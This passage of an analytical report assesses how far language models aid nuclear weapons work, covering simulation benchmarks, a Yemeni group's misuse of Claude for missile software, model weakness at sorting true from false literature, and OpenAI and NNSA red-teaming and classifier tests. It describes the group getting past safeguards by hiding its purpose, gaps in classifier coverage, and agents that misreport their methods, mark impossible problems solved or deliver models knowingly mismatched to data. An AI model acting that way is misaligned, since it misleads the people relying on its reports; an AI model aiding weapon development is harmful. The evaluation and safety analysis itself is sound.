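| MANIAC, Los Alamos, 1952 | 10,000 | 8 orders slower |
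| World's fastest computer, 1965 | About 3 million | 5 to 6 orders slower |
| Los Alamos's fastest, 1990 | About 1 billion | 3 orders slower |
| Roadrunner, Los Alamos, 2008 | 1 quadrillion | 3 orders faster |

A job that would have taken the fastest computer of 1965 a year would take the laptop about a minute and a half. Programs rarely reach a machine's top speed, but even at a hundredth of it the laptop would finish in under three hours. Most weapons in the American stockpile date from the 1970s and 1980s, so their designers used computers at least a thousand times slower than a laptop.

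For a time the United States restricted exports of the computers themselves. In 1996 it required a licence to sell military users in countries such as China and Russia any computer capable of more than 2 billion theoretical operations a second. Three years later Apple advertised a desktop computer as a supercomputer that fell under the export rules. By 2002 the government had raised the limit for those countries to 190 billion, because ordinary commercial computers kept exceeding it.

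Computing power therefore stopped being the constraint about twenty years before ChatGPT appeared, so it belongs in the baseline and doesn't count as something language models add. Cheap computing also didn't lead to a wave of successful weapons programmes. The programmes that Hymans studied became slower and failed more often over the same decades, which suggests that a shortage of computers had not been holding them back.

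The weapons laboratories still buy some of the fastest computers in the world because the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992 and now relies on simulation to assess its ageing weapons. The US Department of Energy uses these simulations to predict the weapons' performance, safety and reliability and to certify that they function. Certifying a sophisticated weapon without testing it is much more demanding than designing a first one, so the size of these machines is a poor guide to what a newcomer would need.

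In the 1960s, Los Alamos at first turned down the fastest computer on the market because it was extraordinarily hard to program, and chose a slower one with better support.

### What stays scarce

As with the homeowner's estimate of heat loss, the arithmetic is easier than judging what to include. A program will run even if the user has set up the wrong problem, and experienced people make that mistake too. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), a person with eight years' experience of a geochemistry program used it to answer 75 questions. The mistakes came from setting up the simulation, not from reading its output. This was only one person, but the pattern is familiar to people who use such software.

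A simulation also needs accurate data on how materials behave, and the program can't detect errors in that data. Scientists publish a lot of it for ordinary conditions because industry and medicine need it. Conditions inside a nuclear explosion are far harder to measure, and governments keep much of what they know about them secret.

Validation against real measurements is the hardest thing to replace. Engineers distinguish it from verification, which shows only that a program solves its equations correctly. The 1945 Trinity test validated the wartime calculations, and Los Alamos still validates its programs by simulating past nuclear tests and comparing the results with the measurements recorded at the time. The United States conducted more than 1,000 tests, and most of the detailed data are secret.

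Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons is More Important Than Ever* reports that weapon scientists had long depended more on explosions than on theoretical models, and did not fully understand the physics of their own bombs when testing stopped. Simulation has partly replaced full-scale tests in the United States, but only because decades of tests came first. A newcomer with the same computer and equations would have no comparable test data to check the results against.

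The lack matters less to a group that would accept a high risk of failure than to a government that wants a reliable arsenal.

### Controls on scientific software

Software written for weapon design is secret and stays inside the weapons laboratories, while anyone can download open-source physics software. Governments also restrict some civilian programs that they consider sensitive. In the United States, a centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee distributes many of these. Applicants have to identify themselves and their employer, explain what they want the program for, and agree not to pass it on. Export rules can add a further review for foreigners.

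About 50 governments coordinate their nuclear export rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines cover software as well as equipment but exempt software already in the public domain. The restrictions also affect legitimate researchers. Texas A&M Engineering's *Using text generating AI to power nuclear research* (2025) describes a researcher at an American university who could not use a common but regulated program for a project on AI agents and had to use what was available to him.

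Controls on physics codes have always had limits, since software is easy to copy and old versions remain useful. They still delay people and let a government see who requests the codes. Language models create a new problem because rules about copying existing codes don't cover a new program that a model writes from published physics.

A new program is not an equal substitute for an established one, though. Much of an established program's value comes from the years users have spent comparing it with experiments and correcting it. A language model can reproduce the equations in an afternoon, but its user would still need measurements to establish that the new program's results can be trusted.

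### What models add to scientific computing

Stewart expected simulation code to be one of the areas where language models were most likely to be of real help, and scientists have since tried them on a wide range of such work. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models* (2025) reports that fourteen teams at Oak Ridge spent a day applying chatbots to fission and fusion research. Models can write and repair programs, operate existing software and explain the output, though they do only some of these tasks well and are unreliable at others.

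#### Reactor physics

*PHITSBench* (Ji and Boriskina, 2026) provides the closest published evidence to nuclear engineering. Ji and Boriskina tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on software that simulates how radiation passes through materials, used for work such as reactor shielding and cancer treatment. Much of the effort in this field goes into preparing and debugging the files that describe a problem, so a model could plausibly save labour there. They counted a task as solved only if the simulation ran and its results closely matched a reference.

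| Task | Number of tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Change an existing simulation | 65 | 95% |
| Repair a broken one | 131 | 70% |
| Write one from a description, without documentation | 86 | 0% |
| The same, with documentation | 86 | 57% |
| The same, with documentation and the ability to run and revise the work | 86 | 66–73% |

The software's specialised input language is rare on the public web, so the model had probably seen little of it in training. The jump from 0% to 57% suggests that the model mainly lacked information about the software and could already do much of the reasoning. Most of the remaining mistakes came from choosing or configuring the wrong physical quantities to record. These are errors of judgement more than of programming, and a user might miss them because a simulation can run normally and still produce meaningless numbers.

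The tasks came from the software's own library of examples, so they were much smaller than a real reactor study. But OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.4, so these success rates are probably too low for current models.

#### Civil and mechanical engineering

Finite element analysis is the standard way to calculate how a bridge or a machine part bends under load. In April 2026, *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* reported that GPT-5.2 had only a limited ability to write correct programs for analysing building frames. Seven months later, *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tested 15 models on harder problems in the same field. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, wrote a correct program in 87.1% of attempts without being able to run its code, while the weakest did so in 32.9%.

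Six of the models also worked as agents that could run and revise their programs. Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of getting a problem right at least once in three attempts, but only a 77.1% chance of getting it right all three times. The difference matters to a novice, who may end up with three programs that disagree and, unlike an expert, be unable to tell which is correct.

The agents tested their own work before submitting it, but 249 submissions were still wrong. In 28.5% of these, the agent had made the same mistake in both the program and the test. With stronger models, the chance of three correct programs in a row rose to 88.8% when Hamdi and colleagues gave the checking to a second agent that could not see the code. Better organisation can therefore solve part of the reliability problem, and a patient user could arrange it. But experts had already decided what to calculate in the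 study, and every task came with a detailed description of the physics and the method.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, tested whether models object to problems that are physically impossible. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with one solvable version and one impossible version, such as a beam carrying a load that would already have made it collapse. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible versions, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected two. Three other recent models together missed 12 of 90. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model mentioned the flaw, solved a corrected problem and still marked the original as solved. A novice looking for the number could easily have missed a warning that a careful engineer would have seen in the full reply.

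#### Errors without warning

Several experiments in other fields found the same kind of failure, in which a program runs but gives a wrong answer. In *Generating a simple silicon detector simulation with an open-weight large language model* (2026), the model's simulation did not match the reference in 29 of 50 runs, but only 4 runs ended in an unresolved program error, so error messages would have alerted the user to few of the failures. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) counted silent errors, which give the user no sign of trouble. A purpose-built system made them in 4 of 30 runs, and a simpler arrangement with the same expert instructions made them in 12.

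A model's explanation of its calculation can also be wrong. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) found that even strong models sometimes described a different method from the one they had used. Novices rely most on these explanations and are least likely to notice when one doesn't match the program.

Language models' main weakness is no longer a lack of physics knowledge. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found that, after experts removed faulty questions, the best models scored close to 90% on most standard physics tests. It also tested AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, and they did not fully solve any of them. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which asked agents to carry out whole research projects, the best agent passed 46 of 168 runs and failed mostly for lack of rigour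 and expert intuition. Both results fit the pattern in the engineering studies, where models do very well once someone has defined the problem but less well when they have to define it themselves.

### The missile projects in Yemen

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used this kind of help in real weapons work. The group had three projects: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. Its members used Claude in place of human software engineers to write the software that steers and stabilises a missile in flight. They ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

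Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests, partly because the group hid its purpose. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which appears to have failed, and within hours its members were asking Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that work offline without Claude.

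The case shows that people will trust a model with much of a weapon project's engineering over a long period. How much the group gained is unclear, because nobody knows how far it would have got by hiring programmers or adapting free software, and Anthropic saw only part of the programme. The security expert Bruce Schneier saw the case as a sign of things to come, writing in *Using AI for Weapons Development* (2026) that AI systems "democratize expertise and capability." One of his readers replied that university rocket clubs build similar control systems without AI. If that reader is right, Claude mostly saved the group time and wages. It may also have spared the group the risk of telling more people about the work.

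Anthropic describes three other groups, in China and Russia, that used Claude to develop weapons software, and says all four groups already had the hardware and knew how to use it. The help that models give may be growing. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that models a year earlier were not as good at tasks such as optimising missile software, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The groups did not use Anthropic's most capable models for this work.

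#### How far missiles resemble nuclear weapons

Missile software is a favourable case for a language model. Much of the code is public, and many people have checked it in flight, because civilian drones and hobby rockets need similar programs. The software is also part of the weapon, so a model can produce a piece of the finished product. A nuclear design calculation only predicts how a device would behave, and someone still has to make the device.

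The larger difference is that rockets are easier to test. A group whose rocket fails can study the failure, change the software and fire another. It can work with imperfect advice because each launch exposes some of the mistakes. A nuclear test would use up scarce fissile material, and an international network of sensors would probably detect the explosion.

The Yemen case bears directly on nuclear weapons in one respect. A state with a warhead also has to deliver it, and long-range missiles are one of the main ways. Faster work on missile software could therefore bring such a state closer to a usable nuclear weapon, even if models added nothing to its knowledge of warheads.

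### Whether a wrong calculation helps or misleads

A novice who trusts a plausible but wrong answer will probably fail, and may waste years or the group's only supply of material. Sceptics can reasonably count this as protection, but it is unreliable, because false confidence can also lead to more attempts, and even a failed attempt could involve theft, violence or a radiation accident.

A wrong calculation can still be useful. A rough answer may be good enough if the task tolerates large errors. A flawed program can also show a learner which quantities matter, and correcting it may be easier than writing one from nothing. These benefits go mainly to people who know enough to suspect a mistake.

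The chance that an answer is right depends on the difficulty of the problem as well as on the checks. Suppose a model's own tests pass 95% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones. If the model writes 100 programs for an easy problem and 80 are correct, 76 correct programs and 6 wrong ones pass, so a program that passes is 93% likely to be right. If only 20 of 100 are correct on a hard problem, 19 correct programs and 24 wrong ones pass, so a program that passes is only 44% likely to be right. These numbers are invented, but in general, passing the same tests is much weaker evidence that a program is right when the problem is hard. Checking the programs for the hard problem against a real measurement would raise the figure to 95% if the same 19 correct programs passed but only one of the 80 wrong ones did.

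There is some evidence that measurements help identify faulty models. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026), agents adjusted models of physical systems to fit experimental data and succeeded in 85 of 138 graded runs. In 48 of the failures, the agent delivered a properly constructed model that behaved wrongly, and 42 of these models already did not match the data the agent had been given. Some agents missed the mismatch, and at least as many saw it and delivered the model anyway. Checking the models against the data could have caught most of these failures. Without data, it would have been much harder to tell the good models from the bad ones.

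A wrong calculation is therefore most likely to mislead a novice working alone, especially on the parts of a weapon problem for which no public measurements exist. As models improve, the novice will get fewer wrong answers but will still have little basis for identifying them.

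## Whether models can tell reliable from erroneous claims in the open literature

A calculation also depends on the published claims it uses, and some published claims about nuclear weapons are wrong. Experts in most sciences eventually point out mistakes, but those best able to correct them in this field usually have to keep quiet.

### Why errors survive

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) forbids people with access to secret nuclear weapon information to confirm or expand on the technical accuracy of such information, or of anything they suspect is secret, when it appears in public. The Department of Energy's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014) forbids staff to mark a passage in a published article as accurate. It allows them to collect articles on a general subject, but not to limit a collection to articles that contain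 secrets.

If officials denied every false claim and declined to discuss the true ones, their refusals would identify the true ones. The department therefore suggests a standard reply, that it does not comment on that type of information. The policy exists to protect secrets, but as a result nobody with access to the facts will correct an author who publishes a wrong guess.

The same regulations presume that basic physics and chemistry are unclassified and that detailed weapon designs are secret. Mistakes about the weapons themselves are therefore likely to last longer than mistakes in the general science, which university scientists can correct as they would in any field.

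Official releases fill only some of the gaps. Alex Wellerstein, who wrote a history of American nuclear secrecy, told D'Agostino (2021), in *Alex Wellerstein pulls back the curtain on nuclear secrecy*, that agencies have reviewed only a small fraction of classified records for release. Officials also differ over what to remove, and two of them once censored the same document for him in slightly different ways. He also said he would not have wanted a security clearance, because it would have put him under the no-comment rule. People who are free to write about the subject therefore usually can't check their conclusions against the secret record, because the access they would need would restrict what they could write.

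Authors without access to classified information have to infer or guess, and later authors may repeat the guess as fact. Government action can also make a claim look more credible. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the journalist Howard Morland from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. Physics Today's *the conundrums of atomic secrecy* asks whether the government leaked the secret itself by trying to suppress his drawings. A lawsuit shows only that officials considered an article sensitive, and is little evidence of which statements in it are right.

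### How errors may hold a novice back

False claims in the open literature can hinder a reader as much as missing information. Someone who has seen only one account may not know that others contradict it. A trained physicist can rule out some errors, but a novice may spend months working from one.

A model that could tell reliable claims from erroneous ones would add something a library does not, even if every claim it marked as reliable had been in print for decades. The US government withheld the bibliography of the Nth Country Experiment, which suggests that it sees value in such sorting.

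How much protection the errors give is unknown. They matter little if they concern minor details or if the work tolerates rough figures. Determining what share of the literature is wrong requires access to the secret record, and people with that access are not allowed to disclose the answer publicly.

A model could try to tell reliable claims from erroneous ones by counting how many sources agree, judging where each claim came from, looking for contradictions within a text, redoing the calculations, or comparing the claims with measurements. Researchers have tested most of these methods in unclassified fields, with very uneven results.

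### Counting agreement

Agreement among authors is good evidence when they have worked independently. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at first, and each author has a 70% chance of being right. If four authors give one answer and a fifth gives the other, the majority is about 93% likely to be right. But if three of the four copied the fourth, there is only one independent opinion on each side, and the chance falls to 50%. These numbers are invented, but a reader who counts copies as independent confirmation will be overconfident in the same way.

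Nobody seems to have measured how often writers on nuclear weapons copy one another. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 news articles nearly duplicated an article from another outlet. The researchers then showed four models false claims about invented people, so that the models had no prior knowledge to rely on. The table gives the share of false claims each model accepted.

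| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the number of reports didn't help them tell the two apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro made good use of the note, but without it accepted every false claim that three reports made in different words. Writers of books and articles usually put claims in their own words and don't always say where they got them. Software can't easily identify the missing sources. The copy detector that Metales and colleagues used recognised 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that language models had reworded.

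Today's strongest models are much more capable than these four and may be harder to fool. They would still need evidence of who copied whom, which the texts may not contain.

#### Errors learned in training

Models also pick up claims during training. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the largest models in the main experiment gave the correct solution 59% of the weight, compared with the 50% expected from a model that merely reproduced what it had read. When the errors came from one false rule applied consistently, models of every size showed no preference for the correct solutions.

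With one exception among the false rules that Krestnikov tried, training filtered out some scattered mistakes but not systematic ones, such as a mistake that many authors share. Repeated false statements can also displace facts a model has already learned. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, further trained existing models on a mixture of true and false statements about well-known facts. When a tenth of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to 27% to 33% when half were false, and to more than 55% when at least nine-tenths were false.

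Both experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a leading model would do. But the same problem is still hard to avoid when only the false version of a claim has been published.

Looking up more documents may not help a model recognize errors. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt an error from an outside source more often when it matches a wrong answer they already rate as plausible. A model that learned a common error in training might find the same error in a search and become more confident in it.

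### Judging the source

Like many readers, language models can favour a claim because of who made it. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models on conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations. Most of the models favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. But when a social media account's claim was shown twice, the models favoured it over the government's. Telling the models to ignore repetition usually didn't undo the effect. In one small model, extra training combined with an instruction to consider the sources reduced it by as much as 79%.

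Developers can probably correct much of a model's weakness in telling reliable claims from erroneous ones, but it is less clear which sources they should teach it to prefer on nuclear matters. An authentic government document may lack the most important passage, and officials may not be free to confirm an outsider's correct claim.

Models are also easily misled about where a claim comes from. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models follow false claims far more often when the prompt attributes them to a credible source. Models gave particular weight to answers from a lookup tool, and most were swayed nearly as much when a user merely said that the tool had given the answer.

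#### Retracted papers

Recognizing a retracted paper should be one of the easier tests of judging a source, since the journal has publicly withdrawn it. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models without internet access on 161 well-known retracted articles. In more than 80% of cases, the models classified the article as not retracted. They produced only 55 false reports of retraction for 34,070 sound articles. Even when they correctly identified a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason for it.

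Other studies tested consumer products. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* compared nine free tools, and the best, ChatGPT 5, handled 8 of 15 retracted articles correctly. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, an older version of ChatGPT answered 93 questions about stem cells and relied on retracted articles for 74 of the answers.

A model that searches online can avoid many of these mistakes because journals publish their retractions. No comparable notices exist for mistaken claims about nuclear weapons, so a search would not solve the problem there.

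### Looking for contradictions

Models do much better when the evidence of a mistake is in the text itself. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) planted 713 errors in machine learning papers and tested whether five models could find them. The best, GPT-5, included the faulty passage in its top ten guesses 39.1% of the time.

A year later, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and tested how well twelve AI reviewing systems detected them. The table shows the highest detection rate any system achieved for each type of error.

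| Planted error | Astrophysics papers | Machine learning papers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or inconsistent number | 91% | 91% |
| Mistake in the mathematics | 76% | 91% |
| General mistake, such as a contradiction between sections | 82% | 84% |
| False account of what a cited paper says | 47% | 60% |

The last row is closest to the nuclear problem. A false account of another paper can be consistent with everything around it, so a reader may need the original to notice the mistake. In astrophysics, the 47% came from Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built to read the cited papers every time. No other system exceeded 27%, including one that could have downloaded the papers but never did. The models did better on machine learning papers, apparently because they had already learned more of that literature. If the original is secret, a model can neither read it nor have learned its contents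 beforehand.

False alarms can also do harm, because a novice might discard a correct equation that a model has flagged. Most of the systems had a low overall rate of false alarms, but their objections to mathematics were much less reliable. On unaltered papers, a largely automatic check classified 30% of these objections as false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

Missing information is harder to notice than a contradiction. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and others by deleting parts of it. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they missed were all deletions.

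A censored government report normally shows where officials have removed material, but a book that relies on the report may give no sign that anything is missing. Even if a model detected the gap, it would have to infer what belonged there.

### Recalculating and measuring

Mathematics papers are the best suited to checking by recalculation because they contain nearly everything needed for the check. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a Google system on 26 mathematics and computer science papers containing 29 errors that had led to corrections or retractions. The system divided each paper into parts, put more effort into the difficult ones and combined the results. It found 89.7% of the errors, while the same underlying model found 55.2% when it read each paper once.

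Human authors had made and published these mistakes, so the result is stronger evidence than a test with planted errors. But the tool also raised wrong objections. When Google offered it to authors at two conferences, only 56% of survey respondents at one and 65% at the other said its comments were mostly or entirely factual. The authors knew their own work well enough to reject the bad comments, but a novice reading someone else's work might not be able to.

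Recalculation can show that a conclusion follows from its starting assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. If several authors use the same wrong figure, a model can repeat each of their calculations correctly and get the same wrong answer every time.

Measurements could settle many conflicts between published claims, but governments guard them most closely, including those used to validate weapon calculations. Without them, a model can still reject a claim that breaks a known law of physics, but it may have no basis for choosing between conflicting claims that are both physically possible.

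Even this partial sorting would help a novice by leaving fewer bad leads to follow. But the remaining errors would be the plausible ones, and the novice might trust them more because a model had already removed the rest.

### Knowing when an answer is uncertain

A model that can't settle a question could still be useful if it gave an accurate estimate of its uncertainty. Researchers call a model well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 90% of the statements it rates as 90% likely to be true should be true.

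*ConfidenceBench (2026)* asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored the probabilities they gave, penalising confident wrong answers most heavily. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a cautious guesser would have. Two models beat the human tester. Larger models and longer reasoning generally improved calibration, but newer models were not always better.

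Models can therefore be well calibrated, at least on questions with known answers, but this is harder when they have little to learn from. *Why Language Models Hallucinate (2025)* argues that the usual training methods would produce some confident falsehoods even if the training text contained no errors. In one example, a model gave three different wrong dates for a researcher's birthday, although it was supposed to answer only if it knew the date.

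Errors that many documents share are a separate problem. In most subjects, a model may have good reason to be confident in a claim it has seen in fifty documents. But its confidence could be accurate in chemistry and history and still be badly wrong about a part of weapon physics where all fifty documents derive from a single guess. Developers couldn't detect this by testing the model on other subjects.

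### Why nobody has published a nuclear test

No public study appears to have tested whether models can tell true claims from false ones in texts about nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark (2026)* instead examines how models behave in scenarios about escalation, the spread of weapons and arms control.

Judging from studies in open fields, the leading models can probably find many mistakes in arithmetic, algebra and internal logic in nuclear texts, since such mistakes look much the same in any technical subject. This could considerably help a reader who can't do the mathematics. The detection rates in these studies may understate what current models can do, because most of the experiments were done before companies released stronger models.

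The studies don't show that models could tell which of the most important claims are reliable. In each experiment on finding errors, someone could score the model against a known answer. Most of the errors were also isolated mistakes in otherwise sound papers, and the surrounding literature was correct. Neither condition holds for a claim that many authors have copied and only governments can check. A high score in astrophysics is weak evidence of how well a model would judge such a claim, as is a low score on questions about invented people, where the model had no physics to reason from.

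A public test of how well models tell true nuclear weapons claims from false ones would be dangerous because its answer key would show any reader which claims were true, with or without a model. The choice of questions could also reveal which details the testers considered important. Planting errors in published texts wouldn't avoid the problem, since each planted error would suggest that the testers believed the original statement.

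Keeping the key secret would reduce the danger but not remove it. A malicious user could learn from published scores which model to trust, and the key could leak. The no-comment rule would bar cleared experts from publishing a key, and outsiders could not be sure that theirs was right. The government could also classify the outsiders' key as Restricted Data. The danger would be the same even if every model failed the test, because the testers would still have written the key.

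## What tests of language models on nuclear questions have found

The best-documented public results come from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI asked experts to rate how much help a model gave them, and scored the model on multiple-choice questions. Anthropic worked with the US government and published figures on how well a filter recognises dangerous conversations. Neither company reported comparing people who had a model with people who didn't, as researchers have done in biology, so the results are only indirect evidence of how much models add to the open literature.

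### OpenAI's evaluation of o1

In December 2024 OpenAI released the full version of o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. Its safety report, the *o1 system card* (2024), describes conversations with experts and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

Nine specialists in nuclear and radiological subjects held the conversations. They used a version of o1 that OpenAI had not trained to refuse dangerous requests, because refusals would have obscured what information the model could provide. OpenAI screened the specialists for government and industry experience, taught them its four risk levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical) and gave them a 20-question quiz on the levels. The specialists then tried to get the model to help with steps in making a nuclear or radiological weapon.

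The final ratings were Low for 32 of the 42 conversations and Medium for the other 10. The specialists first rated four conversations High, but other experts reviewed those and lowered them to Low or Medium. OpenAI describes no similar review of conversations that started with a lower rating, so the process could only correct ratings that were too high. The four changes also show that specialists who had learned the same definitions could disagree by at least one level.

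The absence of High ratings is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if one in 20 conversations of this kind deserved a High rating, a set of 42 would contain none about 12% of the time. Someone seriously trying to build a weapon would also hold far more than 42 conversations and build on earlier answers.

Experts rated almost a quarter of the conversations with o1 Medium, but OpenAI gave the model an overall rating of Low because the released version refused every prompt rated Medium or High. The overall rating therefore describes the product with its safeguards, and the Medium ratings are a better guide to what the model could add if it didn't refuse.

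#### The multiple-choice questions

Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT, wrote two sets of questions used to test OpenAI's o1. The first had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, emphasizing topics relevant to the spread of weapons. OpenAI reports that o1 did 20% better on it than GPT-4o, an earlier model. The second had 87 harder questions that required expert or tacit knowledge, connections between fields, or extra calculation. The released version of o1 scored 70% on these.

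That 70% is hard to interpret because OpenAI gives no human score to compare it with, and a nuclear specialist might have scored well above or well below it. For a similar test in biology, the same system card reports that the median expert scored 57% and that the experts' most common answers were right 80% of the time. Guessing also inflates multiple-choice scores. If each question had four options, a model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 70%.

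Most of the 87 questions may not have concerned nuclear weapons. Hecla grouped them into nine topics, and only two, enrichment and improvised nuclear devices, bear directly on making one. The others include the sabotage of nuclear facilities and the misuse of radioactive material from hospitals and industry. OpenAI did not publish separate scores for the topics.

The questions and answers were unclassified, so a high score mainly shows that the model knew unclassified material and could reason with it. Sceptics already accept that models know much of the open literature, but they doubt that this knowledge gets anyone closer to a weapon, and a multiple-choice test can't show whether it does.

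OpenAI acknowledged that it could not properly assess some steps in making a weapon because its tests used no classified information or Restricted Data. On the evidence it had, it believed that the released version of o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop nuclear or radiological weapons. It said that a comprehensive evaluation would require help from the US Department of Energy. Models have improved greatly in the two years since, so even a sound conclusion about o1 would be weak evidence about the models people use now.

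### The government's tests of Claude

In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains American nuclear weapons and works to stop others from acquiring them. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude (deliberately trying to get dangerous answers from it) in a secure environment. Staff with access to secret records could check whether Claude had worked out a classified fact from public material, which OpenAI's experts could not do.

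In August 2025, Anthropic announced one product of its work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a classifier that labels conversations about nuclear subjects as concerning or harmless. Anthropic did not say what the NNSA had learned about Claude's knowledge of weapons, so the most informative nuclear test of a language model has no public result on how much the model adds to the open literature.

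#### How they built the classifier

The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it, and they used it to build software that could label conversations in real time.

Checking the classifier was awkward because the NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and Anthropic refined it and repeated the process.

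In the reported test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

#### What a test of 300 prompts can show

Those three percentages are enough to estimate how many of the test prompts were concerning. If the classifier's only mistakes were missing 5.2% of the concerning prompts, and those misses were 3.8% of all prompts, then about 73% of the prompts were concerning. In a set of 300, that is about 220 concerning prompts, of which the classifier missed 11 or 12, and about 80 harmless ones.

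A perfect score on 80 harmless prompts leaves a lot of uncertainty about the false alarm rate in everyday use, where nearly all conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. Suppose, as an invented example, that people hold a million such conversations and ten are real attempts to develop a weapon. The table shows what would happen at three possible false alarm rates.

| True rate of false alarms | Chance of none in a test of 80 harmless prompts | False alarms in a million conversations | Share of flagged conversations that are real attempts |
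|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 10,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 92% | 1,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 100 | About 1 in 12 |

The published test can't distinguish these cases, although they would mean very different amounts of work for the people who review the flags.

The classifier raised some false alarms once Anthropic started using it. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic used a second tool to summarise several flagged conversations together, which gave enough context to recognise these as harmless. Even a high rate of false alarms may be tolerable if a second check removes most of them with little effort.

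The 94.8% detection rate is less sensitive to the size of the test. With about 220 concerning prompts, the range from chance alone is roughly 91% to 97%. A larger problem is that the artificial prompts may not have resembled real attempts. Anthropic acknowledged that they were clear examples and that real conversations were more complex and surprising. It also developed the classifier using such prompts, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that it used them for both training and testing. Software usually does better on material similar to what it was built with. The missile group in Yemen hid its purpose from Claude, and a test made of clear examples is weak evidence of how often the classifier would catch people who do that.

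Outside the planned test, some of Anthropic's own red-teamers sent Claude deliberately alarming prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and it flagged them. Anthropic did not say how many prompts they sent. At that time the classifier monitored only a percentage of Claude's conversations, so the share of all real attempts that it caught would have been lower than its detection rate. If it had monitored a random half of conversations, it would have caught about 47% of attempts.

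#### Detection and uplift

A high detection rate is reassuring about misuse, but it does not show that Claude's answers would have helped much. The classifier labels a conversation by what the user seems to be trying to do, whether or not the answers would help. It should still flag a novice's alarming question even if any library could supply the answer and the novice gains almost nothing from it.

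This also makes a classifier practical. Anthropic could build one without first settling how much Claude adds to the open literature, and it is useful either way. Even if models add little, it still identifies people whose intentions should worry the authorities.

#### Khlaaf's criticism

Khlaaf's objection that a model can't reveal secrets missing from its training data also limits what probing it can prove. If the NNSA's staff had failed to get anything sensitive out of Claude, the most likely reason might be that the model contained no sensitive information. Their failure would not show that they had asked the right questions, or that a list of warning signs based on their work was complete.

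The objection is strong against any claim that the tests proved Claude safe or the classifier comprehensive, but it is a weaker reason not to test. The Livermore physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had no secret documents either, and the laboratory still classified what they worked out. A model that reasons well from public physics might also reach something the government considers secret, and only testers with access to classified information could tell.

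Anthropic says it needs to keep checking whether models can give users dangerous technical knowledge as they become more capable, and that it is continuing the evaluations with the NNSA. On that reasoning, a test that finds nothing is still useful as a baseline for later models. But the public can't make the comparison unless the NNSA or Anthropic publishes at least the direction of the results.

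### How Restricted Data law affects testing

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, so an outside researcher who gets a model to produce accurate information about weapon design might accidentally create a secret document.

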